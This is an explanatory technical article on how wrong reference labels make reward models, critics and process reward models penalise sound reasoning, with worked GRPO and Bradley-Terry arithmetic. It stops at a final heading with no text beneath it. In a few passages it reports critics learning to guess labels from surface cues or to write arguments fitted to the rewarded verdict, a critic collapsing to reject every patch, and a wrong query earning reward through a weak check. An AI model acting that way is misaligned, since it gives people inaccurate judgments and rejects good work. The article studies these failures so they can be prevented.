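# Reward models that penalise correct reasoning because of wrong labels, and how independent checks can correct them

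## Reward models, critics and the labels they learn from

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, another model or a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model is a model trained to supply these scores. A critic is a language model that writes a critique of an output, usually ending in a verdict of correct or incorrect. Both learn from labels, which are the recorded answers, preferences, marks for individual steps or test results that are treated as correct during training. Some labels are wrong, and training on them lowers the scores of sound reasoning and raises the scores of reasoning that makes the same mistake as the label.

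### A wrong reference query in Spider

Spider is a widely used dataset for text-to-SQL, the task of translating English questions into SQL queries for relational databases. It has 10,181 questions over 200 databases. Each question has one reference query, and evaluators score a model's query by comparing it with that reference.

One question in Spider's development split, which researchers keep for evaluation, is "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights." Its reference query uses the condition `count(*) > 10`, which leaves out airlines with exactly ten flights. The condition should be `count(*) >= 10`. Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur (2022) identified this mistake in *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-to-SQL Systems*, after reviewing their own system's errors and finding a handful of faulty references. There is little reason to expect text-to-SQL training data to be better,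 since it remains largely unverified, according to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026).

If a developer trains a model on this question and one airline in the database has exactly ten flights, the correct query, which uses `>= 10`, returns that airline. The reference query leaves it out, so the results differ and the correct query earns no reward. A query that uses the incorrect `> 10` earns full reward.

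A careful critic would judge the `> 10` query "incorrect", because "at least 10" includes ten and the query drops any airline with exactly ten flights. But the query is the reference, so its label is "correct", and training counts the critique as a mistake.

The query writer loses reward only if some airline has exactly ten flights. Otherwise both queries return the same rows, the correct query is rewarded, and the error stays hidden. Zeng and colleagues do not report whether the data include such an airline, though running the two queries would show this. The critic is penalised in either case, because a query identical to the reference matches it on every database.

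Many kinds of error can go undetected this way. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, say that a database "distinguishes" two queries if they return different results on it. A database can distinguish `age > 34` from `age >= 34` only if it includes someone aged exactly 34. When they made similarly small changes to Spider's reference queries, a single database failed to distinguish about 5% of the altered queries from the originals. A reward computed only from results cannot detect any error that leaves the results unchanged, which *Reward Blindness* (2026) states as a provable property of such rewards.

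### The models and programs that give the scores

A scalar reward model takes a question and a complete output and returns one number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual construction, which adds a layer to a pre-trained language model to convert its internal state into a score. If the labels show which of two outputs is better, training widens the gap between the preferred output's score and the other's. If they mark single outputs right or wrong, training fits the score to the mark. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to SQL. Its model gives each candidate query for a question a score between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The model gives no reasons for its score, so somebody who sees a low score for the `>= 10` query cannot tell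 from the score whether the operator caused it.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the question and the steps so far. It learns from labels for individual steps. Human annotators can provide these labels, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a language model continue from a given step many times and record how often it reaches the right final answer. This success rate is an imperfect measure of whether the step is correct, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that it penalises some correct steps and rewards some incorrect ones.

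A critic takes in the question and the output, like a scalar reward model, but produces text. Its training usually rewards only the verdict, not the quality of its arguments. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant recipe for training judges, meaning any trained models that assess outputs: the reward is 1 if the final verdict matches the recorded one and 0 if it does not. This reward ignores an annotator's explanation of why one answer is better, even when one is available. *SWE-Critix* (2026), on critics that assess the work of coding agents, uses +1 for a verdict that agrees with the unit-test result and −1 for any other. One exception is *RefCritic* (2025), which adds a second reward for how much a critique helps another model improve its solution.

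The last of these components, the verifier, is the program or model that compares an output with a reference answer or test suite and returns the reward. Training that relies on a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For SQL, it runs the output query and the reference query and compares the rows. Such a program has no training data, but it treats the reference as correct, so errors in the reference carry over into the reward. A model used as a verifier can add mistakes it learned from its own labels. Some papers, including *Test-Time Verification*, also call a trained reward model a verifier.

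### How a score becomes a push on the model

A common training algorithm in RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. The model in training writes several outputs to the same question, the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts each reward into an "advantage":

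$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four queries for the airline question, one with the correct `>= 10` and three with the incorrect `> 10`, and at least one airline in the database has exactly ten flights. The faulty reference gives the correct query a reward of 0 and each wrong query a reward of 1. These rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the correct query's normalised reward is (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73 and each wrong query's is +0.58.

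| Sampled query | Faulty reference (`> 10`) | Corrected reference (`>= 10`) | Either reference, no airline with exactly ten flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 10` (one output) | r = 0, A = −1.73 | r = 1, A = +1.73 | r = 1, A = 0 |
| `> 10` (three outputs) | r = 1, A = +0.58 | r = 0, A = −0.58 | r = 1, A = 0 |

One missing character in the reference reverses every sign. In the right-hand column all four rewards are equal, so the group teaches the model nothing about the operator. (The standard deviation there is zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by it.)

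The formula penalises a correct output most heavily when it is the only one in its group that the verifier rejects. In a group of G outputs, its advantage is then −√(G − 1), which is −1.73 for a group of four and −2.65 for a group of eight. A model that usually writes `> 10` is therefore pushed hardest away from `>= 10` on the rare occasions when it writes the correct version. Some variants of GRPO drop the standard deviation, which changes the size of the push but not its direction. When the reward covers the whole output, every token also receives the same advantage, so the penalty applies equally to the join, the grouping and the correct reading of "at least".

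The same arithmetic applies to critics. If four critiques assess the `> 10` query and only one faults it, that critique gets −1.73. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same result as 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or change of scale.

### False negatives, false positives and noise

A false negative is a correct output or step that the scoring marks wrong, and a false positive is a wrong one that it marks correct. The airline reference produces both, since it rejects `>= 10` and accepts `> 10`. A false positive for the model that writes the query also leads to a false negative for the model that critiques it, because a critique that correctly faults the accepted query is marked wrong.

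The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Both rates depend on what the developer means by correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, observes that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to track valid reasoning, but not an error if only the answer matters.

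Label noise means wrong labels. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic noise by what the errors depend on. Random errors don't depend on any feature of the question or output, except possibly whether the output is correct. An experimenter can create them by flipping a randomly chosen 20% of the rewards. Systematic errors depend on some other property of the question or output. In one of the paper's experiments, the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a particular formatting mark, and in another it rejected correct answers in English. A model can learn to avoid or exploit such a pattern, so the error rates may change during training, whereas under random noise they stay constant.

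The airline error is systematic within its own question, because every output that respects "at least" is penalised each time the question comes up, and sampling more outputs does not average the error away. Across the whole dataset, it might be an isolated mistake or part of a pattern of confusing "at least" with "more than", and one example cannot show which. A pattern would do more damage, because a model could learn the confusion and apply it to questions whose own reference answers are correct.

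### Wrong labels, faulty comparisons and conflicting labels

People often file three different problems under noisy labels, and each needs its own repair.

The airline reference is a wrong label. So is another Spider reference that Zhong and colleagues found, which asks for cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. The bounds are reversed, so the query returns nothing on any database. Sometimes the query is correct but the stored data are wrong. *GBV-SQL* (2025) describes a Spider database of flights in which stray spaces in the text fields make many official reference queries fail. In all these cases, someone has to correct the dataset.

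A faulty comparison can make the reward wrong even when the label is right. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares strings may reject one when the label is the other. A comparison can also accept a wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked "How many flights depart from 'APG'?" and wrote a query that counts the flights arriving there. Spider's exact-match program, which compares queries clause by clause, accepted the query because it replaced both the departure column and the arrival column with the airport code that they refer to. Comparing the queries' results can also fail if the database is too uniform. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) asked a model how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, and it counted orders instead. Each buyer in the original data had placed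 one order, so both counts were 10 and the wrong query earned the full reward. On a modified copy of the data, the right count was 12 and the model's query gave 15.

The airline question can have both a wrong reference and a weak comparison. Suppose someone corrects the reference to `>= 10`, but no airline in the database has exactly ten flights. The `> 10` query still passes and is still labelled "correct", and a critic that faults it is still penalised, now because the comparison is too weak to tell the two queries apart. Strengthening the comparison before correcting the reference is riskier. Rai and colleagues strengthen the comparison by running queries on extra copies of the database, and they reasonably place wrong references outside the scope of their method. If the reference still reads `> 10` and one of the copies happens to include an airline with exactly ten flights, the correct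 query, which used to pass, now fails and is penalised.

Conflicting labels don't always mean that someone made a mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists fatigue, subjectivity and the ambiguity of crowdsourced tasks as sources of error in preference data. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button produces a wrong label. But two annotators can also prefer different answers without either being wrong, because they value brevity differently or because the task describes airlines with an undefined word like "busy" instead of an exact condition like "at least 10".

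Errors in reward scores matter because the scores determine what later models learn. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, and reward models are still used to select among outputs after training. Developers also cannot assume that human review has caught the bad labels. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI on human feedback. The critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless", but they also reported bugs that did not exist. When a critic disagrees with a label, either may be wrong, and a reward for agreeing with the label penalises the critic in both cases.

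## How a wrong label teaches a judge to penalise sound reasoning

A judge learns from thousands of labels, so one wrong label rarely determines what it learns. The number of wrong labels for the same kind of reasoning matters more, as does how training weights them against the correct ones. This weighting differs between scalar reward models and critics.

### Reversed preference pairs

Scalar reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the preference labels into scores. It assumes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect this strength imperfectly. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

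$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-t)}$$

and the loss for one labelled pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the winner according to the label and $y_l$ is the loser. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The strength of the push is $1 - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, which is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite outcome. Labels that contradict the model therefore push hardest.

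Suppose a reward model already prefers the `>= 10` query for the airline question to the `> 10` query with probability 0.9. Another correctly labelled pair of this kind pushes the model further towards `>= 10` with a strength of 0.1, while a pair with the label reversed pushes it towards `> 10` with a strength of 0.9, enough to cancel nine correct labels. These effects balance when the model's probability equals the share of labels that favour `>= 10`, so training moves the model towards that share.

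Now let $P$ be the probability that careful annotators prefer the better answer, and suppose that errors reverse a share $e$ of the labels, regardless of which answer won. The labels then favour the better answer with probability

$$q = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.25$, the learned preference $q$ is 0.70. The better answer still scores higher, but the score gap, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, falls from 2.20 to 0.85.

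| Share of labels reversed | Learned preference for the better answer | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| 25% | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 |

The same formula can be written as $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(P - \tfrac12)$. When $e$ is below 50%, reversed labels bring the scores closer together without changing their order, but above 50% the model prefers the worse answer. A narrow gap is still a problem, because a model trained on limited data makes other errors too, and these can more easily reverse a close comparison.

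One kind of pair within a dataset could easily have more than half its labels reversed, even though few whole datasets do. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, for example, 500 might depend on a boundary phrase such as "at least", and annotators who misread the phrase might reverse the labels on 300 of them. Only 3% of all labels would be wrong, but 60% of the labels for this kind of pair would be, and the learned preference for these pairs would be 0.42. The reward model would then give the higher score to queries that drop the boundary case.

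This can only happen if the model can detect the kind from the text. Boundary phrases are easy to detect, and so is answer length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with patterned noise, in which the flips depend on answer length. If nothing in the text sets the mislabelled pairs apart, the model cannot treat them differently, and the 300 errors act like a random flip rate of 3%.

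The formula describes the result training would reach with many pairs of each kind. A large network can also memorise individual labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* derives the reason from the expected loss. If an input's label is wrong with probability ρ, that loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones. Ordinary training minimises the sum, so when ρ is high, the model mostly fits the wrong labels.

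### What happens when experimenters reverse the labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how fast the gap closes, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies. Wu reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random, trained two Bradley–Terry reward models at each level and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The average gap in scores halved at 16% reversed labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and at 33% for Gemma (2 billion).

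The formula gives a halving point of about 19% when $P$ is 0.9, and never more than 25%. DeBERTa's result fits this fairly well, but Gemma's halving point was higher than the formula allows. Both models were trained for only one pass over the data, and HH-RLHF already contained errors before Wu added any, so the formula is better for predicting the direction of the effect than the result for a particular network.

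DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ordered correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, as one would expect if most pairs keep their order while the gap between their scores narrows. Someone who monitors only accuracy would miss most of the change. With 30% reversed, the model ordered about a fifth of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and the correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

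Wu also reversed the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the labels on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. The flip formula doesn't predict this difference. If anything, it suggests that a model should learn to prefer the lower-scored answer in wide-gap pairs when all their labels are reversed. Wu attributes the difference to narrow-gap pairs supplying a disproportionate share of the learning signal, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

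Errors on close pairs are not always so harmful. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions, yet the scaling trend predicted by the theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper drew those labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, errors are most common on the closest pairs, but the better answer is still more likely to win in every pair, so extra data can average the errors out. Wu reversed every close pair in the chosen group, so more data of the same kind would repeat the errors.

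Wu's pairs are ordinary conversations, so they don't show whether a reward model trained on wrong labels penalises sound reasoning in particular. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Beyond Binary Preferences* because they report results by category. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate the difference between two answers on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of the ratings with random levels and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs.

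A random level often falls on the correct side of zero, so far fewer preferences change direction than are replaced. If the original rating was not a tie, three of the seven levels reverse it, so replacing 25% of the ratings reverses about 11%.

| Ratings replaced at random | Preferences reversed (approx.) | Accuracy on reasoning | Average over four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
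| 25% | 11% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

The average score falls steadily, to near chance once the ratings carry no information. The reasoning score drops by eight points at the mildest level and by eighteen at the next, then recovers. A model trained on purely random ratings still orders two thirds of the reasoning pairs correctly, perhaps because some surface feature happens to occur with the right answers in that category.

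In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted ratings up or down by one level, which cannot reverse a preference. When they shifted every rating, the reasoning score rose to 88.1%. The score can evidently move by eight points without any reversed labels, so the early drop under random noise is weak evidence of harm to reasoning. A second benchmark, RM-Bench, is not much help here because the model's scores had little room to fall. With clean ratings, it scored only 55.8% on mathematics and 51.5% on code. The models also used a loss designed for graded ratings instead of the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

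*Optimal Transport* labels single answers rather than pairs. It converted the ratings in three datasets into positive or negative labels, reversed 20% of the training labels in each direction and kept the test labels clean. It then trained a small three-layer network on top of a frozen language model. Compared with ordinary training, a method that leaves out suspicious examples reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

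A network could have some of that error without misjudging any answer. If it recognised every good answer but matched the frequencies of the corrupted labels, it would output 0.8 where the true label is 1 and 0.2 where it is 0, giving a squared error of 0.04. The paper does not report results for ordinary training on clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the reversed labels and how much from the difficulty of the task. It also does not report the error on reasoning separately.

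### Critics that must match a label

A critic gives a verdict that either matches the recorded one or doesn't, so it has no score to compress. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters partly on critiquing code. The model reads a programming problem and a candidate program, writes a critique and ends with "True" or "False". It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if the verdict is wrong or missing. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) uses the same rule for a general-purpose judge.

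*Critique-Coder* runs each program on up to 30 tests and labels it True if it passes more than 80% of them. Ruan and colleagues chose this lenient threshold because correct programs sometimes time out on slow tests. But a program that fails five of its 30 tests is also labelled True. If those failures reveal a real bug, a critique that finds the bug and answers "False" gets no reward.

Some pipelines may even concentrate doubtful labels in the reinforcement-learning stage. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a judge of short stories, sets aside the human-labelled examples on which its teacher models gave inconsistent predictions or favoured a story because of its position. It then uses these examples as the judge's first reinforcement-learning set and treats the human labels as correct. Hard examples are useful for training, but an example can also look hard because its label is wrong.

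*Critique-Coder* samples eight critiques per problem, so the airline question can serve as an example with a group of that size. The critic reads the query with `count(*) > 10`, whose label is "correct" because it is the reference. Six critiques notice that it leaves out airlines with exactly ten flights and answer "incorrect". Two approve it. The six get a reward of 0 and the two get 1, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

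$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58, \qquad A_{\text{approving}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = +1.73$$

Three quarters of the critiques were right, and training makes all of them less likely. The balance changes as approval becomes more common.

| Sound critiques out of eight | Advantage of each sound critique | Advantage of each approving critique |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none in group |
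| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 6 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 0 | none in group | 0 |

If all eight critiques find the fault, as in the top row, their rewards are equal and the wrong label has no effect. A critic that finds this fault 99% of the time will find it in all eight critiques in about 92% of groups, while one that finds it 75% of the time will do so in only 10%. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage on questions that the critic gets right often but not reliably.

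Correcting the label would not help in the case shown in the bottom row, because once the critic has stopped finding the fault, the group contains no sound critique to reinforce. This case becomes more likely when a judge is trained on verdicts alone. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, such training reduces the variety of a model's outputs over time, and so narrows the range of criteria that a judge tries.

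### The argument goes down with the verdict

As with a query, every token of a critique gets the same advantage. In the airline example, each correct statement about the boundary gets −0.58, as does the verdict. If an approving critique claims that `>` and "at least" mean the same thing, that claim gets +1.73.

Training makes the content that distinguishes the sound critiques from the approving ones less likely, and here that content is the correct reading of the question. If all eight critiques begin with the statement that the query groups flights by airline, the effects on that sentence roughly cancel out, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The observation that "at least 10" includes ten appears only in the six sound critiques, whose advantages add up to about −3.5, so it becomes less likely.

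Length can make this worse. The version of GRPO that Ruan and colleagues use averages over the tokens of each output, so each token in a short critique gets a stronger push. If a sound critique takes 400 tokens and an approving one takes 50, each token of the approving critique gets a push about 24 times as strong as each token of the sound one. Careful critiques tend to be longer than approvals such as "the query matches the question", though the ratio will vary.

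A critic can raise its reward after this in several ways:

- It can approve queries of this kind without checking the boundary.
- It can guess the label from superficial cues, such as whether a query looks like the usual references. With only two possible verdicts, guessing often pays. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of the correct verdicts of leading judges.
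- It can settle on the verdict that usually earns the reward and then write an argument to fit it. In the airline case, that would mean explaining why ten flights somehow fall short of "at least 10".

Only the last of these produces a written argument that is plainly false. A critic that has merely stopped checking boundaries may write only true sentences, so an auditor looking for false statements would find nothing wrong.

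The effect on the critic also depends on the share of wrong labels for the same kind of reasoning. If that share is $e$, a sound verdict earns $1 - e$ on average and the opposite verdict earns $e$. The difference is $1 - 2e$, the same factor as in the Bradley–Terry calculation, and it changes sign at 50%. A reward model trained on pairs with 60% of labels reversed settles at a preference of 0.42, close to indifference, but with the same share of wrong labels, a critic maximises its reward by giving the wrong verdict every time, which earns 0.6 on average, more than any mixture of verdicts. Developers often add penalties for moving too far from the original model, and these can stop the critic before it reaches that point.

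When fewer than half the labels are wrong, a consistently sound critic still gets the most reward, provided it sees many problems of the same kind and learns from their average. A rare kind of problem may appear in training only a few times, and if two of its three labels are wrong, training pushes the critic toward the wrong judgment on that kind of problem.

Few experiments, if any, have tested this account of critics by reversing a known share of labels, training a critic by reinforcement learning and counting how many sound critiques it stops writing. Wang and colleagues describe noise in the training of judges, but they mean correct verdicts that rest on bad critiques, and they don't alter the labels. The nearest evidence is that rewarding only the verdict can weaken a judge's reasoning even when no labels are deliberately corrupted. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), such training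 lowered the agreement between judges' reasons and human reasons, and a reward that required both a correct verdict and a correct rationale raised it from 25% to 37%. The algorithm determines the direction in which a mislabelled example pushes a critic, but the size of the effect over a whole training run is unknown.

### Collapse without any wrong labels

A critic can reject sound work for reasons other than wrong labels. *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* describes a 2025 case at the cloud company Nebius. Its engineers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to read the record of a coding agent's work and judge the final patch "GOOD" or "BAD", for a reward of 1 or 0. The critic quickly learned to answer "BAD" every time, regardless of its own reasoning.

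The engineers traced the collapse to having far more failed attempts than successful ones among the examples. Nebius does not give the ratio, but suppose it was 80 to 20. Even with every label correct, a critic that always answers "BAD" then gets an average reward of 0.8, more than a critic that reads each patch and is right 75% of the time. Using equal numbers of good and bad attempts cut the reward for a constant answer to 0.5 and largely solved the problem. The published prompt may have contributed, since it instructs the critic to answer "BAD" whenever it has a reason for doubt. But it is very unlikely to have been the main cause, because the untrained model was too lenient with the same prompt.

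Class imbalance makes a critic favour one verdict on everything, so it rejects good and bad patches alike and its verdict stops following from its argument. Wrong labels with a pattern instead change the verdict on particular kinds of work. For example, a critic may handle joins and grouping well but approve every faulty boundary. If a critic rejects everything, the first thing to try is therefore balancing the examples and training again.

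Balancing the classes does not correct wrong labels. If 30 of 100 patches are correct and a faulty test fails 10 of those 30, the labels become 20 good and 80 bad, which also makes the classes less balanced. The developer can equalise the classes by keeping the 20 good examples and a random 20 of the bad ones, but on average one in eight of the "BAD" labels will still be wrong, the same proportion as before.

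Developers can also make a critic more vulnerable to wrong labels by changing the rewards. Nebius wanted a critic that rarely approved a bad patch, so in one version it gave a reward of 1 for a correct rejection, 0.5 for a correct approval, 0 for rejecting a good patch and −1 for approving a bad one. Suppose the critic is certain that a patch is correct, but a share $e$ of such patches are labelled "BAD". The average reward is $0.5(1-e) - e$ for approving and $e$ for rejecting. Rejecting therefore has the higher average reward once $e$ exceeds 20%, compared with 50% under equal rewards. The choice made sense for Nebius, which used the critic to pick one patch out of ten, but it calls for cleaner labels on correct patches.

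Two of Nebius's examples show that a label can conflict with reasonable criticism even when it records the test result accurately. In one, a patch was meant to make a documentation tool list nothing for modules that declare an empty list of public names. The patch passed the tests, so it was labelled "GOOD". The stricter critic rejected it because it put the check in code shared with classes and other objects, where the check might have side effects. That is a fair concern about the design, but a verdict-matching reward would give the critic no credit for raising it.

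In the other example, a critic confidently approved a patch that changed one function but missed a wrapper in another file. The agent had never opened that file, so the critic could not have known about the wrapper. The label correctly marked the patch as a failure, but the critic could have matched it only by distrusting every patch from an agent that had not searched the whole repository. Nebius judged that this rule would reject too many good patches to be worth learning.

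## Why correct steps are labelled wrong in process reward models

Process reward models need a label for every step, but most datasets record only the final answer. Developers can pay people to label the steps, copy the solution's outcome to every step, or sample continuations from each step and count how many reach the reference answer. All three methods label some correct steps as wrong.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example of a correct step receiving a low score. To work out 2121 − 212 in base 3, a model converts the numbers to 70 and 23 in base 10, subtracts to get 47, and converts that back to 1202. Every step is correct. A process reward model trained on sampled continuations gave the conversion of 2121 a score of 91 out of 100, but gave the conversion of 212, which uses the same method, only 40.

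### Labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, an early hand-labelled dataset from OpenAI that researchers still use for comparison. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. To join the project, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test, so some of their labels could be wrong.

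Other sound steps were labelled negative because of the labelling instructions. To get a positive label, a step had to be correct, reasonable and limited to computations that are easy to verify. Everything else was negative, including a long calculation done correctly in one line. This rule may be good for encouraging readable solutions, but a developer who takes "negative" to mean "false" will train a model to treat some correct work as an error.

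Labellers also saw the reference answer, which could help them resolve their own misunderstandings. About 86% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, because Lightman and colleagues chose ones that their reward model rated highly but the answer check rejected. If the reference answer was wrong, a labeller might see a sound solution that disagreed with it. Because many of the other solutions did contain an error, the labeller would have good reason to look for one in the sound solution too.

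### Copied outcomes

Labelling every step by whether the final answer matches the reference takes almost no effort, but when the answer is wrong, even the sound steps before the first mistake are labelled wrong. In PRM800K, only 14% of solutions end correctly, but labellers marked 73% of the steps as correct, so this method would probably have mislabelled most of the correct steps.

A correct step scores higher if it also appears in solutions that succeed. Suppose many solutions to a problem open with the same correct line, and 30% of them reach the right answer. The line is then labelled "right" 30% of the time, and a model trained on enough of these examples will score it at about 0.3. An equally correct line in a problem that 90% of solutions get right will score about 0.9. The score therefore depends on how hard the problem was for the model that wrote the solutions.

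### Sampled continuations

Monte Carlo estimation labels a reasoning step by sampling continuations from it, often eight per step. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 if none does.

Suppose a step is sound, but the problem is hard and the model finishes it correctly only 20% of the time. If the continuations are independent, the probability that all eight fail is

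$$(1 - 0.2)^8 = 0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

so about 17% of such steps get a hard label of "wrong". The table gives the same probability for other success rates and numbers of samples.

| Chance of finishing correctly from a sound step | All 8 samples fail | All 16 fail | All 32 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

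Sampling more continuations makes a correct step less likely to be labelled wrong, but it also makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled correct. If 5% of continuations from a wrong step reach the right answer, that step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct with eight samples and an 81% chance with 32. More samples also require more computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations at eight per step.

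Requiring more than one successful completion causes more sound steps to be labelled wrong. If a step needs two successes out of eight, a sound step whose completions succeed 20% of the time fails about half the time. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at the Qwen team (2025) found that reward models got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend accepting a step after a single success. Soft labels don't avoid the problem, because the same step gets an average label of 0.2 however many completions the developer samples.

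The errors also add up over a solution. If a solution has five correct steps and the model reaches the right answer from each of them 20% of the time, the chance that at least one gets a wrong hard label is 60%. The model usually succeeds more often from later steps, so the real figure should be lower.

This account predicts that correct steps are mislabelled most often on hard problems, and two studies support it. Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels from four models with ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. The labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions that the sampling model rarely solved. The error rate therefore varies with difficulty, which is a problem for any statistical correction that assumes a constant rate.

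Zhang and colleagues tested how such labels affect a reward model by labelling the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once by using a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then measured the share of ProcessBench's fully correct solutions that each model passed without flagging any step. With Monte Carlo labels, the share was 91% on primary-school problems, 72% on the harder MATH problems and 41% on olympiad problems. With the judge's labels, it was at least 94% on every subset. The Monte Carlo model also found fewer of the real errors in the olympiad solutions (13% against 25%), so greater strictness alone doesn't explain why it flagged more correct solutions. Some of the judge's advantage may come from its size, but this is the clearest evidence that training on Monte Carlo labels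 can make a model penalise sound reasoning.

Wrong labels don't always make a reward model reject correct solutions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on Math-Shepherd, an older dataset with Monte Carlo labels, it passed 94% of the correct olympiad solutions. But it found only 7% of the errors, so it was passing nearly everything.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer can also cause a correct step to be labelled wrong. Suppose someone recorded the answer to the base-3 problem as 1212 instead of 1202. A competent model that continues from the first conversion reaches 1202 all eight times, but none of these answers matches the reference, so the correct first step is labelled wrong. Many pipelines, including that of Zhang and colleagues, drop everything after the first step labelled wrong, so only the first step of this correct solution remains,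 marked as an error.

When the recorded answer is wrong, drawing more samples doesn't fix the labels. A better sampling model makes them worse, because it reaches the true answer more reliably and so matches the recorded one less often. Any sound step that leads away from the recorded answer may be labelled wrong, however easy the problem. If that answer is 1212, a step with a mistake that leads to 1212 is labelled "right". Labelling each step by copying the outcome of the whole solution has the same weakness.

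### What the noise-aware method repairs

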